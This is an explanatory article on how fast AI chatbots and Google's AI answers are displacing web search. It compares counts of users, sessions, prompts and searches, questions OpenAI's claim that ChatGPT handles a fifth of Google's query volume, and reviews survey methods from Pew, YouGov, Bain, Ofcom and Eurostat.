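# How Fast AI Chatbots Are Displacing Web Search

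## What web search, chatbots and displacement mean here

Web search means typing a question or a few words into a search engine, such as Google or Bing, and getting back a ranked list of links to websites. For about twenty-five years, most people with an internet connection looked things up this way. Since late 2022, a growing number of them have put the same questions to chatbots, conversational AI products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which write out an answer instead. Google's search engine now also writes its own answers above the links, and sometimes in place of them.

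Published figures on how fast chatbots are displacing web search differ widely, mostly because companies, pollsters and researchers count different things. Another reason is that the products overlap more than their names suggest.

### How each product arrives at an answer

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Google divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. During crawling, a program called Googlebot downloads web pages. There is no central registry of pages, so Googlebot finds new ones by following links from pages it already has or by using lists that site owners submit. During indexing, software analyses the text, titles, images and video on each page, groups near-duplicates, picks the most representative one and stores the result in a database called the index. Google does not index every page. Serving begins when a person enters a query.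 Google finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by relevance and quality, using hundreds of factors that can include the searcher's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops, for example, returns different results in Paris than in Hong Kong. Google does not accept payment for higher rankings, but it sells separate, labelled slots to advertisers.

A web search returns a list of pages that may contain the answer. The searcher has to pick a link, read the page and judge it. The website gets a visit, which may bring in advertising income or a subscription.

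A chatbot can answer a question without looking anything up. It runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that a company has adjusted until the model is good at predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the process with an unfinished sentence about a woman who turned some other way instead of left. Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. The weights shift slightly after each batch of text, and over millions of sentences the model comes to rate "right" and "around" as more likely than words that make no sense. When a user asks a question, the trained model writes its reply by predicting one likely word at a time. Some randomness remains, so the same question can get different answers.

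According to OpenAI, the weights contain no copies of the training pages. The model may still repeat a passage in full, and OpenAI removes duplicates from its data to lower that risk. For looking things up, it matters more that a model answering from training alone consults no pages as it writes and can't cover events later than its training data.

AI search avoids both problems by fetching pages before writing an answer. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), a study of American households' browsing records, uses the term for any system that retrieves information from the web and has a language model write an answer grounded in it. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, or the user can turn search on manually. When it uses an outside search provider, ChatGPT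 typically rewrites the question as one or more short queries. For example, it might turn a researcher's question about new cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8 into "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". It may send narrower queries after seeing the results, and its reply can include links to its sources.

Google has two products of this type. AI Overviews are written summaries above the links, and AI Mode is a conversational page where a written answer replaces the list. Both draw on the same index as ordinary search. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the ranking system picks out relevant pages and the model writes from their content. Google's systems may also split one question into several related queries and run them at the same time, a technique called query fan-out. In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system might search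 for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent weeds. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews appear only on searches where they add something to the ordinary results, and often they don't.

### When the products arrived

All of this reached the public within about two and a half years.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which at this point answers from training alone.
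- 14 May 2024: Google starts to roll out AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, as Reid (2024), its head of search, announced in *Generative AI in Search*.
- 31 October 2024: OpenAI launches ChatGPT Search for paying subscribers and people on a waiting list. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) also records the two later openings, to all logged-in users on 16 December 2024 and to people without accounts on 5 February 2025.
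- 20 May 2025: Google begins opening AI Mode to everyone in the United States, after a test earlier that year, according to Reid (2025) in *AI in Search*.

The boundaries between these products keep changing. Google's *A new era for AI Search* explains that, since May 2026, a follow-up question typed under an AI Overview leads into AI Mode. In mid-November, Schwartz (2026), who covers search engines for a trade site, reported in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* that Google was testing results pages without the AI Mode tab or the follow-up box. His *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* describes a button that, by the end of the month, let users switch between ordinary search and AI Mode on Google's home page. Regulators have also classed a chatbot as a search engine. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital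 Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Whether the person got an AI-written answer, and whose AI wrote it, is therefore a better guide to what happened to a question than the product's name, which is a poor one.

### Three shifts, five units

Suppose that in 2021 a man searches Google for help with the weeds in his lawn. He makes three searches, opens three websites and spends fifteen minutes in total, three on Google's pages and twelve on the websites.

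In 2026 he may ask ChatGPT the question instead of Google. He sends two prompts in one conversation, spends five minutes, opens no website, and goes out to buy a weeding fork.

Or he searches Google as he always did, reads the AI Overview, asks one follow-up in AI Mode and goes out to buy the same fork. Google has kept him as a user, but the three websites have lost his visit, just as they would have if he had gone to ChatGPT.

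The remaining possibility is that he would never have searched. He would have lived with the weeds or asked a neighbour, and he asks ChatGPT only because he already has it open for something else. In that case, Google and the websites lose nothing.

People who write about the decline of search often treat these three shifts as one. The table shows how each shift changes the usual counts, compared with what the man would otherwise have done.

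| Unit | The question moves from Google to a chatbot | The question stays with Google, and Google's AI settles it | The question is new and goes to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Google: no change, as he still uses it for other things. Chatbot: one more user, if he is new to it | No change | Chatbot: one more user, if he is new to it |
| Sessions | Google −1, chatbot +1 | No change | Chatbot +1 |
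| Queries and prompts | Google −3, chatbot +2 | Google −1 (a search and a follow-up replace three searches) | Chatbot +2 |
| Clicks to websites | −3 | −3 | No change |
| Minutes | Google −3, websites −12, chatbot +5 | Google +2, websites −12 | Chatbot +5 |

Counting people is the least precise method, because it captures the adoption of a new product but misses nearly everything that happens afterwards. In the desktop panel that Shi and colleagues used, the share of active American households visiting ChatGPT in a month rose from 4.6% in October 2024 to a peak of about 7.9% in the first half of 2025 or soon after, while the share searching on Google stayed near 49%. Those figures could be the same whether ChatGPT users took half their questions away from Google or none of them.

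Sessions and queries are different units. One chatbot conversation can include a dozen prompts, and a single prompt can trigger several automated queries. Shi and colleagues treat repeated page loads of one ChatGPT conversation as a single session unless more than an hour passes between them. They count every load of a search results page as a search, even a reload of the same query. Both rules are sensible, but a ratio of the two counts compares sessions with individual page loads.

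Query counts can also change when the number of questions people have does not. Google says that one question in AI Mode can replace several earlier searches, which lowers the count. Follow-up questions raise it. In May 2026, Google announced that search queries had reached an all-time high in the previous quarter. This is decent evidence that people have not abandoned Google's search box, but it doesn't show whether links or AI-written text answered those queries, and a record total could hide a good deal of both kinds of movement.

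Clicks do fall when Google's AI answers a question, which hurts websites. But the click row shows −3 in both of its first two columns, so a publisher who sees visits fall can't tell from that alone whether readers went to ChatGPT or stayed on Google's page. Even before chatbots and AI answers, many searches ended without a visit to an outside site, such as when the searcher only wanted the weather or a football score.

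Comparing minutes spent understates chatbots' share of questions if a chatbot answers in five minutes what used to take fifteen. But people also spend many of their chatbot minutes on letter-writing, coding and conversation rather than looking things up, which overstates that share. Which effect is larger will depend on the user.

The table's outer columns are identical in every row on the chatbot's side. Even with OpenAI's complete logs, nobody could tell which lawn questions would otherwise have gone to Google and which would not have been asked at all.

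### The share, and what counts as displaced

Since every unit misses something, the quantity to estimate is a share of questions: of all the information seeking that people do through search engines and chatbots, how much ends in an AI-written answer? Information seeking means trying to find something out, as opposed to having a text written, a task done or a conversation. In symbols,

AI share = (C + E) / (C + E + L)

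where C is the number of questions that a chatbot's answer settles, E the number that a search engine's own AI settles, and L all the other questions people put to search engines, most of which send them to the links. Keeping C and E apart matters, because they belong to different companies and only C involves anyone leaving Google.

C includes chatbot answers drawn from training as well as from AI search. A person who asks ChatGPT what "escrow" means has looked something up, even if the system fetched no page. Shi and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not count such questions when it claimed in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached one-fifth of Google's.

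The word "settles" in the definition is imprecise. An AI Overview that someone scrolls past has not settled their question. The case is harder when someone reads a chatbot's answer and then checks it on a medical website. A workable rule is to assign the question to whichever answer the person finally relied on. Browsing records don't show this directly, so any estimate has to approximate it.

Displacement is narrower than the AI share. A question counts as displaced only if it would have gone to a search engine's links and an AI answer now settles it. Suppose that out of 100 questions, chatbots settle 20, Google's AI settles 30, and 50 remain. The AI share is 50%. Suppose also that, without AI answers, people would have searched for 12 of the 20 questions that chatbots settled and 24 of the 30 that Google's AI settled. Then 36 questions are displaced, or about 42% of the 86 searches people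 would have made. The other 14 are new questions, which add to the reach of the companies that run the models but take no visits away from websites.

The numbers 12 and 24 are hard to estimate because they describe something that didn't happen, which economists call the counterfactual. A simple before-and-after comparison is a poor substitute, because people's need for information also changes for other reasons, such as moving house, falling ill or starting a course. A student who begins a degree in September may start using ChatGPT and search Google more in the same week, and the comparison would make it look as if the chatbot had caused the extra searches.

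Researchers therefore look for a comparison group. One approach compares households that start using a chatbot with households that start later. The result also depends on how long researchers measure. Shi and colleagues found that searches rose briefly after adoption and fell later. An earlier study, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, found no detectable change for about five months and then a decline. A study that stopped after two months would have found no displacement. Households also choose when to adopt, so Shi and colleagues separately used a date that OpenAI chose, 5 February 2025.

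Google can run a stronger test because it controls what people see. From September 2024 to April 2025 it compared users who got AI Overviews with users who didn't, counting only queries of the type that would trigger one. Reid reported that in large markets such as the United States and India the overviews raised usage for those queries by more than 10%. The comparison provides a proper counterfactual, though Google has an obvious interest in the result. But because it counts queries, we can't tell whether the extra ones were new questions, follow-ups to old ones, or questions that would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT. We also can't tell how many of the other queries still led anybody to a link.

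The estimate of displacement also depends on what the imagined world leaves out. If it lacks only ChatGPT, many of the questions people ask ChatGPT in 2026 would go to Google and end in an AI Overview, and few links would gain a reader. Those questions would lead people to links if the imagined world had no AI-written answers at all, which is the comparison that displacement as defined above requires. A study of chatbot adopters in a period when Google already shows AI Overviews to everyone can make only the first comparison. The fall in searching that it finds may therefore include searches that Google's AI would have answered anyway, and it misses the questions that Google's AI answered without anyone changing their habits.

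## Counting searches and chatbot questions

No company publishes the numerator and denominator of the AI share in the same unit. OpenAI mostly reports weekly users, Google occasionally reports searches, and the outside analytics firms that track both report visits and sessions. Estimating the share means combining figures that don't quite match, which takes five steps.

1. Choose a unit. Prompts and searches come closest to questions. Sessions are a poorer choice, and users poorer still.
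2. Find the chatbot count and the search count in that unit, for the same months and the same countries.
3. Remove chatbot use that isn't information seeking.
4. Include the mobile apps, on both sides if possible.
5. Vary every doubtful input across its plausible range and see how far the result moves.

Most published figures skip at least one step. In November 2024, Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a firm that studies online audiences, put ChatGPT at 4.33% of the search market and Google at 83.54%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024). He stated two assumptions, that every prompt is a search and that web traffic without apps is a close enough measure of use. Only about half of ChatGPT messages ask for information or advice, so counting them all as searches roughly doubles ChatGPT's total, but leaving out the apps shrinks it by much more. The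 marketing agency Graphite estimates in *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* that mobile apps accounted for 83% of chatbot sessions worldwide at the end of 2025, and 75% of those in the United States.

Visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5 times between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled over a similar period. Website visits leveled off in the autumn of 2025. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) suggests that people were moving to the app, which the web figures miss.

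### OpenAI's one-fifth

Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT at OpenAI, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT handles roughly one-fifth as many "search-like queries" as Google. If that is right, ChatGPT handles several times as many searches as Bing, whose share of the search market Kantrowitz put at 5%.

Fry's figure probably counts only questions that ChatGPT searches the web to answer, but he defined a search in two ways. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes the narrower rule: "Every time you ask a question and go search the web, that's a search." Fry's examples were questions about people and places, and questions about money or health that need up-to-date answers. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, he also defined a search as basically anything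 that people used to take to a search engine. Only this broader rule includes questions that ChatGPT answers from training alone, such as how to boil an egg. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese account of a story in The Verge, reports that the count leaves out definitions of terms and simple instructions, which fits the narrower rule.

The Google side of the comparison is even less clear, because Fry gave no search figure, period or region for it. Google's last published total, from March 2025, was more than 5 trillion searches a year. OpenAI may have used that total, an outside estimate or something else.

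OpenAI also has reasons to want a large number. It sells advertising in ChatGPT, at an annual rate that Fry put above a billion dollars, and may go public early in 2027. It chose which ratio to publish, though these incentives don't make the figure wrong.

Another problem with the narrow rule is that OpenAI's engineers partly decide how often ChatGPT searches. Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, examined more than a billion lines of US clickstream data from phones and computers, covering October 2024 to February 2026. According to MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries*, the share of ChatGPT sessions that used web search ranged from 15% to 66.3%. It was 46% in late 2024 and 34.5% in February 2026, after declining every month from November. OpenAI released many models and updates over that period, and any of them may have changed how readily ChatGPT searched the web.

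Suppose a million people ask ChatGPT the same questions in March and April, and an update in between raises the search share from 15% to 66.3%. Under the narrow rule, the number of searches more than quadruples, even though nobody has left Google.

Similarweb, which estimates traffic to websites and apps, instead tracked whether the answer cites a web page, which users can see. In Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*, the proportion of US ChatGPT prompts with a citation rose from about 1.6% in June 2025 to 6.8% in May 2026. It was about 23% for travel and under 4% for professional services. These numbers are far below Semrush's. Part of the gap exists because Semrush counts sessions rather than prompts, and one prompt that triggers a search is presumably enough to mark a whole session as using search. But the typical session in Semrush's data had fewer than two prompts, so this can't explain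 most of the gap. ChatGPT may often search without citing anything, or the two companies' panels may produce different results.

### Redoing the sum with newer inputs

Five trillion searches a year is 13.7 billion a day, and a fifth of that is 2.7 billion. The newest public count of ChatGPT prompts, from July 2025, is 2.5 billion a day. Ahrefs, another seller of search-marketing software, divided that count by Google's 13.7 billion and got "nearly a fifth", as Ehsan notes. This is close to Fry's figure, but the two aren't comparable because Ahrefs included all prompts, such as coding and letter-writing, while Fry says he counts only searches. In February 2026, Ahrefs estimated that traditional search queries on ChatGPT were about 12% of Google's volume. Another firm, seoClarity, estimated 7.5%.

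The figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day needs updating. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, when that figure was still current, and 1.2 billion by November 2026. If each user sends as many prompts as before, the total is now about 3.75 billion a day. Session counts give a similar result. Graphite estimated 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September 2026, or about 2 billion a day (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). At 1.75 prompts per session, Semrush's last reading, that makes 3.6 billion prompts a day. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is mildly reassuring. The table uses 3.7 billion.

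Google's total is also out of date, but there is no newer figure to replace it. The table therefore shows both the old total of 13.7 billion searches a day and an estimate of 16.2 billion for October 2026. The estimate is based on a guess that searches have grown 10% a year since January 2025.

| ChatGPT prompts that count as searches | Prompts a day | Relative to Google at 13.7 billion | Relative to Google at 16.2 billion |
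|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3.7 billion | 27% | 23% |
| 66.3% (highest share of sessions using search, Semrush) | 2.5 billion | 18% | 15% |
| 52% (messages asking for information or advice) | 1.9 billion | 14% | 12% |
| 34.5% (share of sessions using search, February 2026, Semrush) | 1.3 billion | 9% | 8% |
| 15% (lowest share of sessions using search, Semrush) | 0.6 billion | 4% | 3% |
| 6.8% (prompts with a citation, May 2026, Similarweb) | 0.3 billion | 2% | 2% |

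The estimates range from 2% to 27%, almost entirely because they count different prompts. Uncertainty about Google's total changes each row by at most a few percentage points.

To reach a full fifth, ChatGPT would have to search the web for about 74% of all prompts, or 88% with the higher Google figure. Both shares are above the highest that Semrush recorded. They also seem too high, given that only about half of messages are requests for information or advice.

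The one-fifth figure could still be right. People may send many more prompts each than they did in 2025, or newer models may search far more often than the ones Semrush observed. OpenAI may also have used a smaller Google figure, or counted the automated queries that ChatGPT sends out rather than the questions people ask. If ChatGPT searched for 34.5% of prompts and sent two queries each time, it would produce about 2.6 billion queries a day, which is close to a fifth of 13.7 billion. Fry's wording suggests one search per question, but he wasn't explaining how searches were counted.

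Only OpenAI has the logs, but the public data support an estimate of a tenth much better than a fifth, at least if the aim is to count questions that people would recognise as searches.

Even if ChatGPT receives exactly a fifth as many queries as Google, its share of their combined total would be 16.7%, or 20 of every 120 queries. The "20% of search" reported in headlines comes from dividing ChatGPT's queries by Google's alone.

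AI's share is more than a sixth, because some of Google's 100 queries also end in an AI-written answer. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026, according to *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). If that share holds for Google as a whole, about 27 of the 120 queries, or 22%, went to ChatGPT or AI Mode. This doesn't include AI Overviews or other chatbots.

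### Counting sessions instead

Graphite avoided the question of what counts as a search by counting sessions instead. It compared the combined website visits and app sessions of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok and Claude) with visits to the websites of six search engines. All the traffic figures came from Similarweb. Worldwide, the chatbots had 45 billion sessions a month, or 56% as many as the search engines. In the United States, they had 5.4 billion, or 34% as many.

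Graphite then used OpenAI's breakdown of ChatGPT messages by purpose to count only those asking for information or advice. This cut the ratio to 28% worldwide and 17% in the United States. Graphite calls these figures an upper bound because many of the questions, such as how to handle a difficult conversation with a manager, would never have gone to a search engine.

Graphite compared Similarweb's web figures with click records from eight websites and found that the two moved together closely, with a median correlation of 0.86. It had no such records for apps, which account for 83% of chatbot sessions, so the app figures call for some caution.

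App sessions and web visits are also counted differently. A web visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, while an app session lasts as long as the person is using the app. Someone who looks something up four times in twenty minutes may register as four sessions in the ChatGPT app but one visit to Google's website. Graphite left out the search engines' own apps, saying that relatively few people use them. Comparing sessions with visits and leaving out these apps both make chatbots look bigger relative to search.

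The largest distortion comes from counting sessions, because a Google visit includes more searches than a ChatGPT session includes prompts. Similarweb recorded 852.3 billion visits to Google in 2024, and Google reported more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about six searches per visit. Semrush found about 1.2 prompts per ChatGPT session for most of 2025, and dividing OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily prompts by Graphite's own session count gives about 1.9. Counting prompts and searches instead of sessions lowers Graphite's 28% to between 6% and 9%.

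That is close to the estimates from Ahrefs and seoClarity, and far below 28%. The conversion probably overcorrects, because people may need fewer prompts than searches for the same question, as the man with weeds in his lawn did. A ratio of questions above 9% and well below 28% seems reasonable for the end of 2025, but it is hard to be more exact with this kind of data.

Graphite's study also contains a "fifth", which is easy to confuse with OpenAI's. It gives ChatGPT 20% of all search-related traffic worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, and Google 71%. Measured against Google alone, ChatGPT would be at 28%, considerably more than Fry's fifth from a year earlier.

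The study's author, Ethan Smith, is the chief executive of Graphite, which sells help with appearing in search results and chatbots' answers. He states that he has a financial interest in arguing that search and chatbots are both large and growing. This may bear on his broader conclusion that search hasn't shrunk and that chatbot use has added to it. Graphite reports that the combined total grew 26% worldwide, but gives the starting point as 2024 in one place and early 2023 in another. Semrush and Similarweb also sell software to companies that want to be found by AI, so this incentive is common in the field.

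Graphite's November 2026 update added DeepSeek and covers six chatbots. Together they had 76 billion sessions in September, 37% more than a year earlier. ChatGPT had over 81% of them, and no rival reached 10%. ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat from July 2025 through June 2026 and then began to rise again.

The figures of 45 billion and 76 billion sessions are not directly comparable. Together they imply growth of 69%, but the update reports 37%, which implies about 55 billion sessions in September 2025. One extra chatbot is very unlikely to account for the ten billion difference, so probably either Similarweb revised its estimates or Graphite changed its method.

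The update also dropped the comparison between AI used for search and search engines, which Graphite said it could no longer make reliably, according to *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026). This is probably because the original method's step from 56% to 28% depended on OpenAI's study of ChatGPT messages, whose data ended in June 2025. For later months, Graphite reused the average for April to June of that year. It also assumed that people use other chatbots the same way they use ChatGPT. That was tolerable for December 2025, but by September 2026 the ChatGPT data were fifteen months old, and the other chatbots' share of sessions had grown from about a tenth to almost a fifth. Search engine visits had also become harder to interpret, since a visit to Google may now be a conversation in AI Mode.

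Dropping the ratio was the right decision, but it means the most widely quoted estimate of chatbots' size relative to search has no current version. People will no doubt keep citing the 28% without its date.

### Is Google growing or shrinking?

Counts of Google use seem to contradict each other. On 28 October 2026, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Datos, a company that records web browsing, found nearly 20% fewer searches per US desktop user. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google.

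All three can be true because Pichai's statement is about a total, Datos's finding is about an average within one group, and the 95% is a share of people.

Total searches can rise while one group's average falls. Suppose, for illustration, that US desktop computers produce 10% of Google's searches, that these fall by 20%, and that all other searches rise by 12%. The desktop decline takes 2 points off the total and the other searches add 10.8, so Google's searches grow by almost 9%. Google could then report a record number of searches while Datos recorded a 20% drop in its panel. People may also have moved some searches from desktops to phones, in which case part of the fall has nothing to do with AI.

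Pichai said growth was the highest in five years but gave no rate or total, so it could have been modest or very large. He also didn't say whether a follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a query. Google's Search Console, which shows site owners the queries that brought up their pages, treats each AI Mode follow-up as a new query. GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console* covers the records of 155 websites from June 2025 to September 2026. Alongside ordinary searches, those records include entries such as "yes please", which make sense only as replies to AI Mode. The number of such replies grew 21-fold over the period, from a very low base.

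If Alphabet counts searches the way Search Console does, some of the growth comes from follow-up questions in AI Mode. Goodwin reports that prompts per AI Mode session more than doubled between January and October 2026. If AI Mode accounts for 6.8% of all Google searches, it has added at most 7.3% to the rest since its launch. The true addition is smaller, since many AI Mode questions replace ordinary searches. But 7% would be a lot for a service as mature as Google, so this way of counting could plausibly make an ordinary year look like the best in five.

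A product change also seems to have increased AI Mode usage. Similarweb's report on the year to May 2026 found that usage was levelling off and starting to dip. A change that May directed follow-up questions into AI Mode, and by October usage had surged. Goodwin attributes the surge to AI Overviews.

Chatbots can also increase Google queries in a less artificial way. People who get a recommendation from ChatGPT often search Google for the brand's name afterwards, and Google records this as an ordinary search.

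Revenue can't substitute for the missing query count. Alphabet's revenue from "Search and other" grew 19% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when it reached $63.35 billion. Revenue growth slowed while query growth, by Pichai's account, sped up. Philipp Schindler, Alphabet's chief business officer, explained that AI Mode earns less from each query.

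Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* points out that one Google search in a month is enough to be counted in the 95%. Someone who made 200 searches a month before using ChatGPT and now makes three is still included. The figure was 95% in both September 2025 and May 2026.

Similarweb interprets the overlap as a sign that people add AI to search rather than replace search with it. The overlap does show that people have not abandoned Google altogether in large numbers, but measuring substitution also requires data on searches per person. The household records that Shi and colleagues used suggest that searches per person are falling. Similarweb's measure also leaves out desktop apps and AI built into other apps, where the company thinks replacement is more likely.

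### How many people use each one

User totals are the most quoted numbers, and they vary the most. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. Fry says ChatGPT added the last 200 million in two months, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already cited 1.2 billion on 29 September, and OpenAI never said when ChatGPT reached 1 billion. Pichai says Google's Gemini app has 1 billion users.

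Similarweb's totals are much lower. The marketing agency Salience quotes them as 494 million for ChatGPT, 310 million for Gemini and 86 million for Claude, with only 29 million people using all three. Some of the difference is timing, since the report covers the year to May 2026, but most of it is probably because the totals leave out app use. The 494 million looks like a count of website visitors, since it fits within the 655 million unique visitors Similarweb gives for all chatbot websites together. Only a minority of ChatGPT use takes place on its website.

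OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users is weekly. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month would appear in a monthly total but in only one weekly total out of four, so comparing this figure with another product's monthly total understates ChatGPT's relative use.

Google's AI answers in search reach more people than any chatbot. In May 2026, Pichai said AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. However, a person counts as an AI Overviews user after typing any search that triggers one, without having to choose it.

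## Reading surveys of how people look things up

Researchers who count chatbot usage have to guess which prompts were questions. Pollsters can ask people directly how they look things up, on any device or app, as well as how old they are, what they trust and whether they check the answers. But surveys measure the share of people who use chatbots to look things up, not the share of questions they take to chatbots, and people answer from memory.

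### What to check before using a figure

Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded, so headlines can report very different figures. YouGov (2026) polled Americans for The Economist from 13 to 16 February 2026 and found that 63% had used AI and 23% used it regularly. Pew Research Center started its own survey the next day. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults ever use a chatbot and 24% use one every day.

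The answer options also affect survey results. In Pew's February survey, 13% of adults said yes when asked whether they ever use chatbots to get news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that when Pew offered a graded scale in August 2026, 35% chose "often", "sometimes" or "rarely". Growth explains little of this gap, because 25% had already chosen one of those answers a year earlier. Many people who do something occasionally seem to say no to a yes-or-no question.

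It also helps to check which group a percentage is a share of. Pew found that 42% of all adults use chatbots to search for information, which is 86% of chatbot users. ABC News's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives the 42% as a share of adults who had used chatbots, about half the rate Pew found for that group. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* gives it as a share of employed adults.

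How people got into the sample matters as much as how many there were. Pew recruits its panel by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, so nobody can volunteer. For the February survey it contacted 5,854 panel members, and 5,119 answered between 17 and 23 February. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points. But only about 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit ended up answering, counting refusals and dropouts along the way. Pew corrects for this by weighting the answers to match the population on age, education, frequency of internet use and other traits. Commercial surveys usually rely on online panels that people join themselves. Weighting can correct the age mix of such a panel, but it can't easily correct for its members' preference for doing things online.

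Memory is the hardest problem to correct. Looking something up takes seconds, and few people could say how many times they did it yesterday. The Reuters Institute acknowledges in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) that faulty recall and the wish to give a respectable answer may push its figures up or down. People may also not notice what they are using. In August 2026, 59% of American adults said they see AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Eddy says in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (2026) that the summaries may have become more common, people may notice them more, or both.

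Almost a third of British online searchers told YouGov they had used an AI assistant in the previous 30 days, yet 58% said they sometimes begin a query with one, according to Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines*. The figures may differ because people took "sometimes" to cover more than a month, or because they counted Google's AI answers in one question and not the other.

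### From "ever" to "first"

Two other American surveys asked about habits rather than experience. The consulting firm Bain surveyed 1,500 consumers in September 2025. Its *Why Consumers Choose an AI Chatbot over a Search Engine* (2026) reports that 56% said they mostly or always use search engines as their default search tool, and 16% said the same of chatbots. The other 28% presumably mix the two. YouGov asked 2,000 US adults where they start for particular tasks and published the results in *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* gives many of them.

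| What Americans said | Share | Base | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used AI | 63% | All adults | YouGov, February 2026 |
| Ever use a chatbot | 49% | All adults | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Ever use a chatbot to search for information | 42% | All adults | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Use a chatbot at least once a day | 24% | All adults | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |
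| Mostly or always use chatbots as their default search tool | 16% | Consumers | Bain, September 2025 |
| Start with AI when they have a specific question | 16% | People who search online | Search Engine Journal, on YouGov's 2026 survey |
| Start with AI when researching a product | 4% | People who search online | Search Engine Journal, on YouGov's 2026 survey |
| Prefer chatbots for getting news | 1% | All adults | Haner, August 2026 |

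The lower rows come closer to measuring displacement, because someone who opens ChatGPT first has probably skipped a search, while someone who has "used AI" may have skipped none. They still count people rather than searches, so Bain's 16% doesn't mean that 16% of searches go to chatbots, although it is easy to quote it that way.

In YouGov's survey, 16% of people who use AI assistants for search call AI their usual starting point. Since 48% of Americans in the survey use AI-assisted search, that comes to about 8% of all respondents, half of Bain's 16%. Another 32% of AI searchers turn to AI after trying other sources, and 27% use it only for specific questions.

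In a Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they don't, and 10% weren't sure. Those who read them belong to a different part of the AI share because they are still using a search engine.

### Official surveys in Britain and the EU

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 people aged 16 and over between 29 September and 28 November 2025, using online panels and face-to-face interviews. Its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% use AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. That figure covers use for any purpose, not only looking things up. It is close to Pew's 49%, which is reassuring given the different methods. Ofcom changed its method that year and calls its trends indicative only, so comparisons with its earlier figures are unreliable.

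The EU's statistical office, Eurostat, has a much larger sample of around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74. But according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), it asked whether they had used generative AI in the previous three months to create content such as text, images, code or video. A woman who had looked up her rash by asking a chatbot whether it was shingles could reasonably answer no. Eurostat's figures are therefore poor evidence on search, though they are good evidence on the spread of generative AI across Europe.

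### Samples of AI users, and marketing firms' panels

A widely shared figure is that 37% of people start their searches with AI instead of Google. It comes from a November 2025 study by the marketing agency Eight Oh Two, whose 500 participants all used AI tools already, according to Voronoi (2026), so it doesn't represent the general public. If the 37% held for the 42% of adults who use chatbots to find information, and everyone else started elsewhere, about 16% of all adults would start with AI, which is in line with Bain's result.

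Percentages from a single survey can also describe different groups. EMARKETER's *AI search carves out a niche for direct answers* reports that 63% of the AI searchers in YouGov's study typically use an assistant to answer a question directly, while only 16% of all online searchers choose AI when they have a specific question.

Marketing firms' panels have a subtler problem, because they look like samples of the whole population. Orbit Media's *The AI-Search Adoption Survey* (2026) covers 1,110 people from all 50 US states, 55% of whom usually or almost always use AI chat for research. The article reports that 72% use AI at least once a day, but its own breakdown (38% many times a day, 24% once a day) adds up to 62%. Pew's figure for daily use from the month before was 24%.

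In April 2026 another firm, Clear Spark Digital, surveyed 2,127 US adults. Only 2.4% had never used an AI tool to find information, according to a press release on the website of the radio station Q92.3. Two months earlier, 51% of Pew's respondents had said they don't use chatbots at all. Some of Clear Spark's respondents may have counted Google's AI summaries as an AI tool, but 30% of Pew's respondents don't read those either. By far the most likely explanation is that Clear Spark's panel includes few people who avoid AI.

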